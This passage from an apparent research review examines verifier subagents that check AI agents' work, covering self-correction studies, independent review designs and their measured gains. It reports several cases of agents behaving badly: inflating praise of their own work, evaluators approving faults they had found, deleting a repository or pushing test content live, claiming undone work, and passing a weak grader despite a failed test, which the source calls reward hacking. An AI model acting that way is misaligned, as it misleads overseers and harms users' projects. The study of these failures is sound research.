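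The proof assumes that a verifier can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. It doesn't rule out an agent taking 100 valid steps without doing what the user asked. Step-level checks can also miss a requirement that no single step was responsible for, such as connecting a button to a function. Checking the finished product can find these gaps, even if the verifier has already approved every step.

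## Who should check, and what the verifier should see

A verifier checking the finished product can find a missing feature only if it doesn't share the misunderstanding that led the main agent to leave it out. The verifier is independent if it is no more likely to go wrong on the tasks the main agent got wrong than on any others. Suppose the agent misreads a requirement on ten tasks in 100, and the verifier also misreads ten in 100. If the two are independent, the verifier will misread about one of the agent's ten and can catch the other nine. If both misread the same ten, the verifier catches none, even though its error rate hasn't changed.

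A verifier can differ from the main agent in its context, role or instruction, model, and evidence. A fresh context leaves out the reasoning that led to the mistake. With a different role or instruction, the verifier can look for faults instead of trying to finish the job. A different model has different training and perhaps different habits. Different evidence, such as the output of a test the agent never ran, can expose an error that neither would notice by reading. The verifier in the regular-expression run differed in all four ways, so we can't tell from that run which one mattered. A plain self-check is a useful place to start because it changes only the instruction.

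### Asking the agent to look again

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had a model answer a question, review its answer, and answer again with the review in its prompt. On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its answers, but it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

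Earlier papers, including *Reflexion*, reported gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to using the correct answers to decide when to stop. This is equivalent to having a verifier that catches every error and raises no false alarms, which nobody has outside a benchmark. GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the correct answers, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds of review without them.

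Some of the reported gains came from a weak first prompt. On a constrained writing task, the *Self-Refine* loop raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. Huang and colleagues then moved the instructions from the feedback prompt into the original request, and the model scored 81.8 without the loop. Adding the loop back lowered the score to 75.1. So it makes sense to state known requirements in the task before adding a verifier to check for them.

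The wording of the review prompt also mattered. After one round of review, GPT-4-Turbo got seven fewer of the 200 maths problems right when asked to report any serious problems, but only one fewer when asked to verify the answer and explain. The samples are small, but asking for faults can evidently produce false alarms.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed papers published up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that a prompted model could improve its own answers on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check one at a time. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback or after training on large amounts of correction data. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was producing the feedback.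 They set apart studies in which a second model gave the feedback, because success there doesn't show that the first model can correct itself.

Both works are dated in one important respect, because they predate reasoning models, which check their work as they solve a problem. Older models were poor at this, and the reasons help explain what has changed.

### The same claim from another speaker

One possibility is that the older models didn't know enough to spot their mistakes. Another is that they could spot them but didn't try. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same error in two places. In the simplest items, the question is what 1 + 1 makes, and the sentence "The answer is 3" appears either at the start of the model's own reply or in the user's message. The wording is otherwise identical. Tsui then measured how often the model still reached the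 right answer, and defined the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower on its own errors. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Tsui attributes the gap to training data, in which model answers rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error cut the blind spot by 89.3%.

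Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. After an error was planted in its own reply, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with its thinking mode off and 89.4% of the time with it on.

Planted errors make the effect look larger than it is in normal use, though. Tsui also took models' own errors that they had failed to correct and presented them to the same models as the user's errors. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui reads this as a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch, since they may or may not have had the knowledge to catch the rest. A verifier design that changed only the speaker would therefore have left about nine in ten of these errors in place.

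Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a version closer to an agent's working conditions. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the agent's own thoughts and kept only the tasks where the agent continued without correcting it. They then asked the agent to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result. In some runs the claim appeared only in the agent's thoughts, while in others the harness also repeated it verbatim as a user message, a tool output, or an entry in the system's memory.

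Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the planted error in logic puzzles when the error appeared only in the model's own thoughts, but flagged it 93% of the time when a user message repeated it. On maths, Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53% to 93%. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and task, at least one label presenting the claim as coming from outside the agent significantly increased the rate, by 23 to 93 percentage points, though each combination had only 30 tasks. Repeating the claim inside the agent's own thoughts barely helped, so the gain didn't come only from drawing attention to the claim.

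Telling the agent to distrust itself didn't work either. With the plain audit request, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 17% of the planted errors in maths. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered this to 3%, while presenting the claim as a memory entry raised it to 70%.

The relabelling changed what the models flagged much more than it changed their final answers. Accuracy barely moved, because the agents often recalculated the result correctly without mentioning the error. This seems to conflict with Tsui's result, which concerns final answers. The results probably differ because Chen, Su and colleagues asked for an audit in every condition, so the agent redid the calculation either way. Explicit flags still matter in a loop, because the harness can only send back errors that an agent has flagged. On a long task, an agent that silently corrects a number in its last message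 may leave the wrong one in a file.

This effect also faded in models that already checked themselves. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B flagged 77% of the errors in its own thoughts, and relabelling them brought no significant improvement. In a small test, DeepSeek-R1 flagged all the errors under every label. These experiments are therefore better evidence for why independent review helped the models of 2023 to 2025 than for how much it helps now. In all of them, the experimenters had already picked out the wrong claim, whereas a verifier reviewing a thousand lines of code has to find it.

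### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

Leniency is harder to correct when no single claim in the work is wrong. In a report on the harness that built the music program, an Anthropic engineer found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person would find it obviously mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can show that the praise is wrong.

The engineer used two agents, a generator that built web pages and an evaluator that opened them in a browser, took screenshots and wrote a critique. The evaluator scored each page on coherence, originality, technical craft and usability, and was given a few scored examples to bring its scores closer to the engineer's preferences. The loop ran for five to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, although the engineer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one.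 The generator was also given the criteria, and its first drafts were already better than pages made without them. Part of the improvement therefore came from a better request, as in the writing task that Huang and colleagues re-examined.

For whole programs, the evaluator also tested the product's interfaces and database. Before each stage, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the two agents revised the proposal until they agreed. One stage, the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 test criteria. If any of the evaluator's grades fell below the threshold, the stage failed and the work went back to the generator with detailed feedback.

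Separating the evaluator from the generator wasn't enough. The evaluator was also Claude, and in early runs it found real faults, convinced itself they were unimportant, and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed unusual cases. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions to address them. After several rounds of this the grading was reasonable, but the evaluator still missed small layout faults and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly. The engineer concluded that making a separate evaluator strict is far easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

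This complicates the detection rate used in the round formula. If an evaluator notices a fault but still approves the product, the fault counts as undetected. A harness maker who measures only the verdicts would blame poor testing, when the problem is how the evaluator weighs what it finds. Harness makers can tell the two apart by reading the logs.

The report compares a single agent with the full harness on a one-sentence request for the game-making program, which was to have a level editor, an editor for the characters' images and a mode for playing the game. The single agent's program looked right at first, but the characters didn't respond to the controls because the code connecting them to the game was broken. The full harness cost over 20 times as much and produced a game that the engineer could play, though it had some odd physics and a wall too high to jump.

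This is one engineer's case report. Each setup was run only once, and the harness's designer judged the results. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the evaluator, because the harness also had a planner, which had design guidance and expanded the sentence into 16 features over ten stages. The single agent also wasn't given the 20 attempts that the same money would have bought. The report is better evidence for the narrower point that a fresh context and a new role don't make a model strict.

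### Whether the verifier needs to be a different model

If a model can verify its own work well, the verifier's independence must come from something other than different training. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested self-checking on office work such as reports, spreadsheets and legal memos. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each checked only its own work, without access to the reference answers or the grading criteria.

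VeriHarness starts from ten attempts at the same task. One verifier run finds where the attempts disagree and checks each version against the source files. A second run tries to disprove the points on which they all agree. A third run, in a fresh context, reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it. In the worked example, two attempts report revenue of 100 million from a draft, while a third reports 120 million from the final accounts. The disagreement leads the first run to the final accounts. All three attempts also label the figure as dollars, and only the second run discovers that the source is in euros.

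The table gives average scores over five benchmarks. All the methods below the first row had the same ten attempts to work with.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Judge reads all ten and picks one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Judge compares pairs, criterion by criterion | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Verifier with tools picks one | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness picks one | 51.6 | 53.7 |
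| Verifier with tools picks and revises | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness picks and revises | 53.4 | 56.1 |

With Gemini, the full system gained 6.7 points on APEX-Agents, a set of banking, law and consulting tasks, and 8.9 on Workspace-Bench Lite, which involves large collections of files. Picking the best of ten attempts accounted for 5.2 and 5.5 of those points, so a loop that repairs a single attempt should gain less. Zhang, Han and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $40 per task before any checking.

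Tools alone helped less than the earlier evidence on search engines and code review might suggest. A verifier that could open the source files and run calculations achieved about half of VeriHarness's gain from selection, roughly the same as a judge that only read the attempts but compared them carefully. Part of the rest came from written skills, which are short descriptions of the errors common in a certain kind of document and how to test for them. Removing them lowered the full system's score by 2.1 points with Gemini and 2.3 with Opus. Running the two investigations in one context instead of two lowered the score by 0.8 points. Neither verifier had the main agent's context, so that figure measures the value of separating the verifiers from each other, not from the main agent.

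The same model can catch its own errors when it has something new, such as a competing answer, an unopened file or a specific fault to look for. It is less reliable at catching errors that all its attempts share. On APEX-Agents, 34% of the values on which all ten Opus attempts agreed were wrong, counting requirements that every attempt left out. If the attempts were independent, all ten would rarely agree on the same mistake. Shared errors also weaken majority voting. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right value 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

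VeriHarness also had trouble with shared errors. When the ten attempts gave the same answer, its selected attempt scored only 0.6 points above the average, compared with 6.1 points when they differed. Only revision can fix an error that all ten contain. In the run that challenged agreement, the verifier never rejected a value that all ten attempts had right, but it tended to stop checking where the attempts had stopped. In about 70% of the shared errors it did not correct, it had checked a correct intermediate result and the mistake was in a later step.

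A different model might not stop in the same place. Quilt's company blog recommends a verifier from another model family, because a fresh context doesn't remove what two runs of the same model share from training, but the post gives no measurements. Zhang, Han and colleagues cite *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that a model's errors correlate with those of a judge from its own family. They didn't test a second model themselves, so their results show that a loop can work without one, but not whether adding one would help.

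But using a verifier from another supplier doesn't guarantee independence. The nine leading judges mentioned earlier were different models, yet they were worth about two independent votes. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and ambiguity in a request affects all of them.

A different model may also be a weaker one, particularly if it was chosen to save money. Suppose the agent's own model, used as a verifier, catches 80% of careless slips but only 20% of misreadings, because it tends to misread the same things as the agent. A cheaper model from another family catches half of each. If three quarters of the agent's errors are slips, its own model catches 65% of all errors and the cheaper model catches 50%. If three quarters are misreadings, its own model catches 35% and the cheaper model still catches 50%. These rates are invented, but the better choice depends on which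 errors the agent makes, and a harness maker can find that out by sorting a sample of its failures. Where the verifier can run the product, it makes sense to improve the evidence and the list of likely faults it is given before paying for a second model.

### What to hand over

Starting the verifier with a fresh context removes the agent's assumptions, but it also removes useful information. If the user changed the request halfway through, a verifier that sees only the original request will report the change as a fault. The verifier needs the request in the user's own words, including later corrections, along with the product, the source files and a way to run things.

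A summary is a poor substitute for the user's original request. In Anthropic's harness, a planner wrote a plan from the user's one-sentence request, the generator proposed criteria that followed the plan, and the evaluator judged each stage against those criteria. The criteria made the tests precise, but if the planner misunderstood the user, the generator and the evaluator would both inherit the mistake. VeriHarness has its verifier compare the finished files with the task description itself to look for requirements that every attempt overlooked, which comparing the attempts with each other would not reveal.

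Sources differ on whether the main agent should see the criteria. Anthropic's generator saw them, and its first drafts improved. Quilt advises hiding some checks from the agent so that it doesn't just aim to pass them. Sharing the requirements but withholding the specific test inputs can reconcile the two approaches. For example, a developer should tell the agent that its pattern has to work wherever the date appears on the line, but doesn't need to tell it which lines the verifier will try.

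The verifier should not see the main agent's reasoning or its closing message, which may persuade the verifier that the work is sound. Whether it should see the record of the agent's actions is less clear. VeriHarness gives the verifier the full record of each attempt, which can show that an agent opened only the draft of a report. But the record also leads the verifier to approach the task the way the agent did. As a compromise, the verifier could examine the product first and open the record only to trace a fault, though VeriHarness doesn't test this.

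The harness then passes the findings back to the main agent, and how it presents them matters too. Chen, Su and colleagues planted false claims on problems that the models had solved correctly. When the claim came from outside, the models adopted it at most 3.3% of the time. When Qwen2.5-72B was also told to treat the claim as true and not verify it, it adopted the claim 70% of the time. An instruction to fix whatever the verifier reports may amount to much the same thing, which is another reason to have the agent reproduce the failing case first.

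## Measured gains from verifier subagents

A verifier adds cost to every task, including those the agent would have got right alone, so it is worth using only if it prevents enough wrong results. Zhang and colleagues made the broadest measurement of this tradeoff, comparing 17 ways of checking an agent's work across seven coding models and recording accuracy and cost for each.

### Seventeen designs in four layers

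The designs fall into four layers. Before the agent starts work, initial instructions (two designs) tell it to run its product, read the actual output and fix any fault. Reminders (three) give the same advice during the work, either after an edit or every few turns. Completion gates (eight) interrupt the agent when it tries to finish and tell it to re-read its changes, run them, or simply keep working. In the four independent-review designs, a verifier with a fresh context tests the work, and the agent gets one chance to revise it.

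The verifier was always Qwen3.7-Plus, whichever model did the work. The agents attempted about 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified. In each SWE-bench task, an agent has to fix a real issue in an open-source project, and automated tests grade the fix. Each model tried each task three times under each design. Without added checking, the agents solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

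The table gives the range of average gains in each layer, in percentage points, with costs as multiples of the baseline.

| Layer | Terminal-Bench gain | Terminal-Bench cost | SWE-bench gain | SWE-bench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 (rejection designs) | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 (rejection designs) |
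| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

On Terminal-Bench, the best review design lowered the failure rate from 44.9% to 35.4%. On SWE-bench, a different design lowered it from 29.1% to 22.5%. Each design reduced failures by a little over a fifth. The compute used for review includes the verifier's tokens and the agent's revisions.

The strongest gate came close to review on accuracy. It sends the blanket message described earlier, that the task is incomplete, when the agent tries to finish or when 80% of the time has gone, whichever comes first. It gained 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench, where it practically tied with the best review design. However, it makes the expensive main model resume work. Agents typically took 12 to 19 more steps after this kind of rejection, compared with four to six after a request to re-read their changes.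 Re-reading was cheaper but gained less than one point on either benchmark.

Reminders produced smaller gains than review but sometimes saved at least as many resources as they used. Without reminders, the agents followed only 6% to 14% of their editing turns with a recognisable check before the next edit. When a reminder arrived after an edit, they ran a check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. The agents also wrote less overall, with 14% to 25% less output on Terminal-Bench.

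Some of these gains had little to do with finding mistakes. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max had to configure a web server. It wrote a plan and stopped when it got no reminder, but with a reminder it finished the configuration, started the server and tested it. Any message that keeps an agent going could have helped.

Extra checking also caused failures. Another task was to set up a server that publishes each branch of a code repository at its own web address. Qwen3.7-Max, told at the start to test its work, deleted the repository to prepare for another test and lost the script that did the publishing. Kimi-K2.7-Code, stopped by a gate, pushed test content to the live branches and left it there. Both runs failed, though the same models passed without the extra instruction. The review designs guard against this by forbidding the verifier to change the product.

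The COBOL repair described earlier is a clear success, since the run without a verifier failed the same grader. But a verifier can also find the right fault without changing the score. In the cancellation task, the verifier started two jobs, cancelled them and found that neither had completed its cleanup. The agent ran out of time before it could finish the repair, and the run failed the grader's cancellation test, as the run without a verifier had.

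### Differences between models

The averages hide large differences between models. The next table averages the changes that Zhang and colleagues report for each model, separately for the four review designs and the 13 designs in which the agent checks its own work.

| Main agent | Terminal-Bench: review | Terminal-Bench: self-check | SWE-bench: review | SWE-bench: self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
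| Qwen3.7-Max | +14.9 | +8.9 | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +10.3 | +9.8 | +4.0 | −0.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | +4.5 | +1.6 | +2.0 | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +9.2 | +6.0 | +4.6 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | +3.0 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | +4.2 | −3.0 | +17.0 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | +7.9 | +1.6 | +9.2 | +9.6 |

On Terminal-Bench, review beat self-checking for all seven models, though by only half a point for Qwen3.8-Max. That model gained about ten points from almost any intervention, so attributing its review gain to the verifier would overstate the verifier's effect.

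The SWE-bench result depends heavily on Kimi, which gained 17 points from review and nothing from self-checking. Without Kimi, the average gain is 3.5 points from review and 2.8 from self-checking. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Flash did better with self-checking than with review, and MiniMax-M2.5 gained as much from being told to run its code as from review by a second model. The evidence for using a separate verifier is therefore fairly strong on Terminal-Bench but thin on SWE-bench.

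The verifier's relative cost also depends on the main agent. The verifier, Qwen3.7-Plus, costs $1.19 per million output tokens, compared with $5.37 for the two Qwen Max models. But MiniMax-M2.5 costs about the same as the verifier, and DeepSeek V4-Flash costs only $0.30, about a quarter as much. DeepSeek V4-Flash also gained the least from review on both benchmarks. The average cost of 1.13 to 1.25 times the baseline is a poor guide for anyone running such a cheap agent.

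### What the verifier saw and how often it looked

In two of the review designs, the verifier received the task and the agent's file changes. In the other two, it also received the agent's reasoning, messages and actions. Within each pair, one verifier was instructed to work from the task's requirements, and the other to try to disprove the agent's claims and assumptions.

The full record helped a little on Terminal-Bench, where agents scored 63.5% and 64.6% with it and 62.7% and 62.0% without. On SWE-bench, the requirements-only instruction produced both the best result (77.5%, without the record) and the worst (74.9%, with it). The record also raised the verifier's own cost by 29% to 43%. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the verifier the task and the changes by default, which is sensible mainly because the record adds cost without consistently improving results.

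They then varied the amount of review on Terminal-Bench. Some runs allowed several rounds, in which the verifier received its earlier checklist and had to test the revised work again. Others gave the same work to several verifiers at once, without access to each other's findings, and combined their objections before the agent revised.

| Review | Accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
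| Two verifiers, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four verifiers, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One verifier, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One verifier, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

The second round added 2.9 points, and the third and fourth together added only half a point. The round formula also predicts shrinking gains, but half a point is too small to show where the limit lies. Four verifiers did almost as well as four rounds and cost 19% less. Verification cost about $0.14 in both set-ups, but with several rounds the main agent has to start work again after each one, which adds to the cost.

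A second round of review raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%. Using several verifiers also risks unnecessary revisions, because a single objection sends the work back. If four verifiers each flagged 10% of correct work independently, the agent would have to revise 34% of its correct results. Here all four verifiers were the same model with the same instructions, so their false alarms probably overlapped, but so did the errors they missed.

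### Games, posters and other visual work

Automatic tests can't measure whether a game is fun to play or a poster looks good, so Zhang and colleagues wrote 18 visual and interactive tasks and had people compare the results. Raters from an internal company team saw a design's output next to the baseline's for the same task and model, without knowing which was which. They followed a short list of actions, such as letting the ball drop in a brick-breaking game to see whether the player lost a life, and then chose the better output.

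Each design's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. The initial instruction and the reminder tested each scored −3.2 points, so raters slightly preferred the work done without them. The one gate tested scored +2.7, and the four review designs scored between +13.2 and +23.8.

Most of the review result comes from one model. Qwen3.8-Max scored between +71 and +92 with a verifier, while no other model got above +27.4 with any design. Leaving it out lowers the four review averages to between about 4 and 13 points. Perhaps its unreviewed products often had a glaring fault that any reviewer would notice. The other models improved less, but they still improved in most cases.

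Telling the verifier that it had to look at the rendered product raised the average score from 21.2 to 23.8 when the verifier saw only the changes, and from 13.2 to 21.6 when it saw the full record. A verifier that sees pages of the agent's reasoning may be more likely to judge the animation from the code. For moving scenes, the instructions required the verifier to capture the screen at two well-separated moments and to treat the animation as frozen if the pictures were identical.

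### How much the comparison can bear

Thirty tasks is a small number for comparing 17 designs, and the exact count is slightly uncertain. Zhang and colleagues describe 31 Terminal-Bench tasks, but nearly all the changes they report are multiples of 1/84, which fits 28 tasks with three runs each. The changes for Qwen3.8-Max fit 25 tasks, and the SWE-bench changes fit 29.

If every run counts as an independent trial, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is roughly seven or eight points for one model's change and nearly three points for an average over all seven models. Many of the single-model changes are smaller than their standard error, so they could be due to chance. The ranking of the four review designs is also unreliable, since the best and worst are less than four points apart.

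The design that showed the verifier only the changes and told it to attack the agent's claims has a Terminal-Bench baseline of 56.8%, while the other 16 rows have a baseline of 55.1%. Measured against 55.1%, that design would have gained 7.6 points instead of 5.9, and the gains from review would range from 6.9 to 9.5 points. The tests of extra rounds and verifiers used the same design.

All 17 designs also share one baseline, so if the baseline runs happened to go badly, every design looks better than it is. This could explain why all 17 had positive averages on Terminal-Bench, including the one that only asked the agent to re-read its changes. Comparing review with self-checking avoids this problem because the baseline cancels out. Review scored higher than self-checking by about four points on Terminal-Bench and three on SWE-bench, though most of the SWE-bench difference came from Kimi.

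The choice of tasks could have made an unlucky baseline more likely. For Terminal-Bench, the team ran four of the models on all 89 tasks without added checking, then chose a mix of tasks that the models usually, sometimes or rarely solved. For SWE-bench, they started with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks and adjusted the set after seeing baseline results. They don't say whether these early runs were also the baseline in the comparison.

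If they do, some tasks will have entered the "usually failed" group through bad luck, and any later run would tend to do better on them. The tasks that the models usually solved would produce the opposite error, so the net effect could go either way. It doesn't look large, since the four models in the early Terminal-Bench runs later gained an average of 8.2 points from review, compared with 7.1 for the three models that weren't in those runs.

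SWE-bench Verified also has problems that would tend to hide a verifier's benefit. *The SWE-bench Illusion* by Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) argues that leading models partly remember the benchmark instead of reasoning about it, and other work questions whether repairs that pass its tests are correct. Both are cited in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026). A verifier can add little when the agent already remembers the fix, and correcting a fault that the tests miss doesn't raise the score.

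Most of the paper's authors work at Alibaba, which makes the verifier and two of the coding models. That is no reason to reject the results, but a replication by another group, using a different verifier and new tasks, would be more useful than further analysis of these runs.

### Checking claims while the agent works

A verifier that waits for the finished product may report too late, as in the cancellation task. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent can submit claims while it works. Separate model runs work out what must hold for a claim to be true, choose a test, run it and review the evidence. If they refute the claim, the agent receives the counterexample with its next request.

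Two rules make this verifier stricter than an ordinary reviewer. First, the requirements for the final product come from the task and some information about the starting files, so the agent can't narrow the goal to whatever it has built. Second, an ordinary program, not a model, turns the test results into a verdict. A missing or failed test never counts as a pass, and only conclusive evidence can refute a claim.

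Sun and colleagues compared one agent with and without this verifier. Both the agent and the verifier used GPT-5.6 Luna. FrontierMath consists of advanced maths problems, and in CyberGym the agent has to find inputs that crash vulnerable programs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with verifier | Only with verifier | Only alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
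| Terminal-Bench | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

On one of the FrontierMath problems, the loop helped where more testing would not have. The agent reached the same wrong answer with and without the verifier. That answer differed from the right one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical test to detect. The verifier refuted it with an algebraic argument, and the agent corrected it.

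Each agent attempted each task only once. A sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would split this unevenly, gives p-values of 0.25, 0.052 and 0.057 for the three benchmarks, so no benchmark's result is convincing alone. Across all three, the set-up with the verifier did better on 30 of the 39 tasks where the two set-ups differed, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

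It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from verification. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the harness also had a completion gate, which sent the agent back up to three times if it tried to stop without a certificate (Sun and colleagues' term for the verifier's record of its evidence). Scores still rose on CyberGym, which had no such gate. But the runs with the verifier took roughly ten times as long, and the plain agent wasn't given the same amount of computation for extra attempts.

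Making more attempts would have been a strong alternative. In a separate set of recorded Terminal-Bench runs, with five attempts per task, at least one attempt passed on 86 of 89 tasks. Sun and colleagues' verifier chose a passing attempt on 80 tasks. A judge that used the same model but only read the record chose a passing attempt on 74. The difference came entirely from the 36 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed. On those tasks, the judge gave 77% of the attempts nearly identical scores, so it was choosing between them based on tiny differences.

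In at least one case, the benchmark's grader was wrong and the verifier was right. The task was to write a program that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvalue (a number that describes how the matrix stretches space) and its eigenvector faster than a standard library does. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found a two-by-two matrix with entries around 10²³ for which the program's answer failed the condition stated in the task. The grader had tested only one matrix of each size for correctness and gave the program full marks. Sun and colleagues present this as reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfied the grader instead of the task. It seems equally accurate to call it an ordinary numerical bug, although the agent delivered the program after one of its own stress tests had reported a failure.

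### The Olympiad loop

Prose proofs are much harder to verify because the verifier has nothing to run. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) built a verification-and-refinement loop for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. One model played every role and had no tools or web access.

The model writes a solution and then tries to improve it. In a separate step, it is prompted to act as a strict grader, checking the proof line by line and reporting problems without fixing them. The grader has to distinguish critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in the justification. It stops checking any steps that depend on a critical error, but after a gap it assumes the step is true and continues, so one report can cover the whole proof.

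An optional step then removes mistaken complaints from the report. The model revises its proof and can clarify a passage if it disagrees with the complaint about it. The loop accepts a proof only if it passes the grader five times, a version of the repeated-pass rule described earlier. Huang and Yang observed that the grader seldom missed critical errors and that rerunning it usually caught those it had missed, but they give no figures.

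The loop solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had scored the same models at 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% after letting each choose the best of 32 attempts. Those percentages must include partial credit, because six problems marked right or wrong couldn't produce them. The two measures therefore aren't quite the same, but the gap is still very large.

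The loop also let the models use far more thinking tokens. Gemini used nearly all of its 32,768 thinking tokens on the first draft, and each later step gave it a new allowance. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure several times where needed, but did not match its total computation to that of the 32 attempts. Some of the gain would probably have appeared if the model had just kept working on its draft.

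MathArena later tested the Gemini version on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, held after the code became public. The loop scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. This is the best evidence for the method because outsiders ran the test on new problems, though it doesn't separate the effect of verification from that of extra thinking either. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) mentions Nomos, another system that achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam competition by generating, scoring and combining solutions in parallel. Nomos didn't use feedback to revise its solutions, so extra computation can produce correct proofs without repair.

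### Detection without repair

All these results reflect both the verifier's ability to find errors and the agent's ability to fix them. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) measured detection alone. Its verifier, Sauron, judged work that an Opus 4.8 agent had already done on 100 simulated personal-assistant tasks, such as auditing someone's subscriptions. Human graders had marked the work against 2,586 written criteria and found that it failed roughly 30% of them.

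Sauron searches the final files and the record of the agent's actions. It proposes claims about what it finds, and a separate check compares each claim with its source. A verdict counts only when checked claims support it. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron flagged 97% of the criteria that people had marked as failed, and 94% of its flags were right. Gandalf, the strongest competing system, flagged 94% of those criteria, and 90% of its flags were right. Sauron cost about $3 per task and Gandalf nearly $4.

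Sauron's F1 score (a combination of the two percentages, with a maximum of 1) fell the most, by 0.15, when it had no access to the record. Removing the separate check on claims lowered the score by only 0.03 and made the system 40% cheaper, which might be a fair trade for everyday work.

The few false alarms could still be a nuisance in a loop. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed the 65 verdicts on which Sauron and the human markers disagreed. In 48 of them, or nearly one for every two tasks, Sauron had applied a criterion more strictly than people did. An agent that acted on these verdicts would often revise work its user was happy with.

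The team also planted faults in other runs and paired each faulty run with a clean version, giving 637 pairs. In some faulty runs, the agent claimed work it had never done. In others, it tried to save something and the save silently failed. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Gandalf, given the full record for this test, caught 74% and raised false alarms on 7%.

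Both rates are much better than the 60% detection and 10% false alarms in the worked example for the round formula, but a verifier in a coding loop is unlikely to match them. Sauron was given its criteria, while a verifier subagent usually has to work out what the task requires. The planted faults also followed templates. On TRAIL, a collection of recorded runs in which people had marked real errors, Sauron located 73% of the errors in general-assistant tasks and identified both location and type for 44%. On coding tasks, the figures were 43% and 10%. Sauron had only the records there and couldn't inspect the files, so its weaker results reflect missing evidence as well as harder errors.

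*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on errors that a formal proof can't catch. It used 12 pairs of programs with machine-checked proofs. In one program of each pair, the proof succeeded only because of a defect in what it assumed or claimed to prove. A GPT-5.6 Sol auditor found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 clean versions. With only 12 pairs, the true rates of finding defects and accepting clean programs could each be as low as 76%.

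### Reviewers that only read

Zhai and colleagues also gave the repairs for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks a second review pass, with a gain close to zero. The reviewers continued from the first repair and couldn't run tests. Eight tasks went from failed to solved and two went from solved to failed, a net gain of 1.2 points that could easily be chance (p = 0.109). On 44 tasks with Claude models, the original repairs solved 33. An ordinary review left 32 solved, and a review that followed the team's written guidance left 33.

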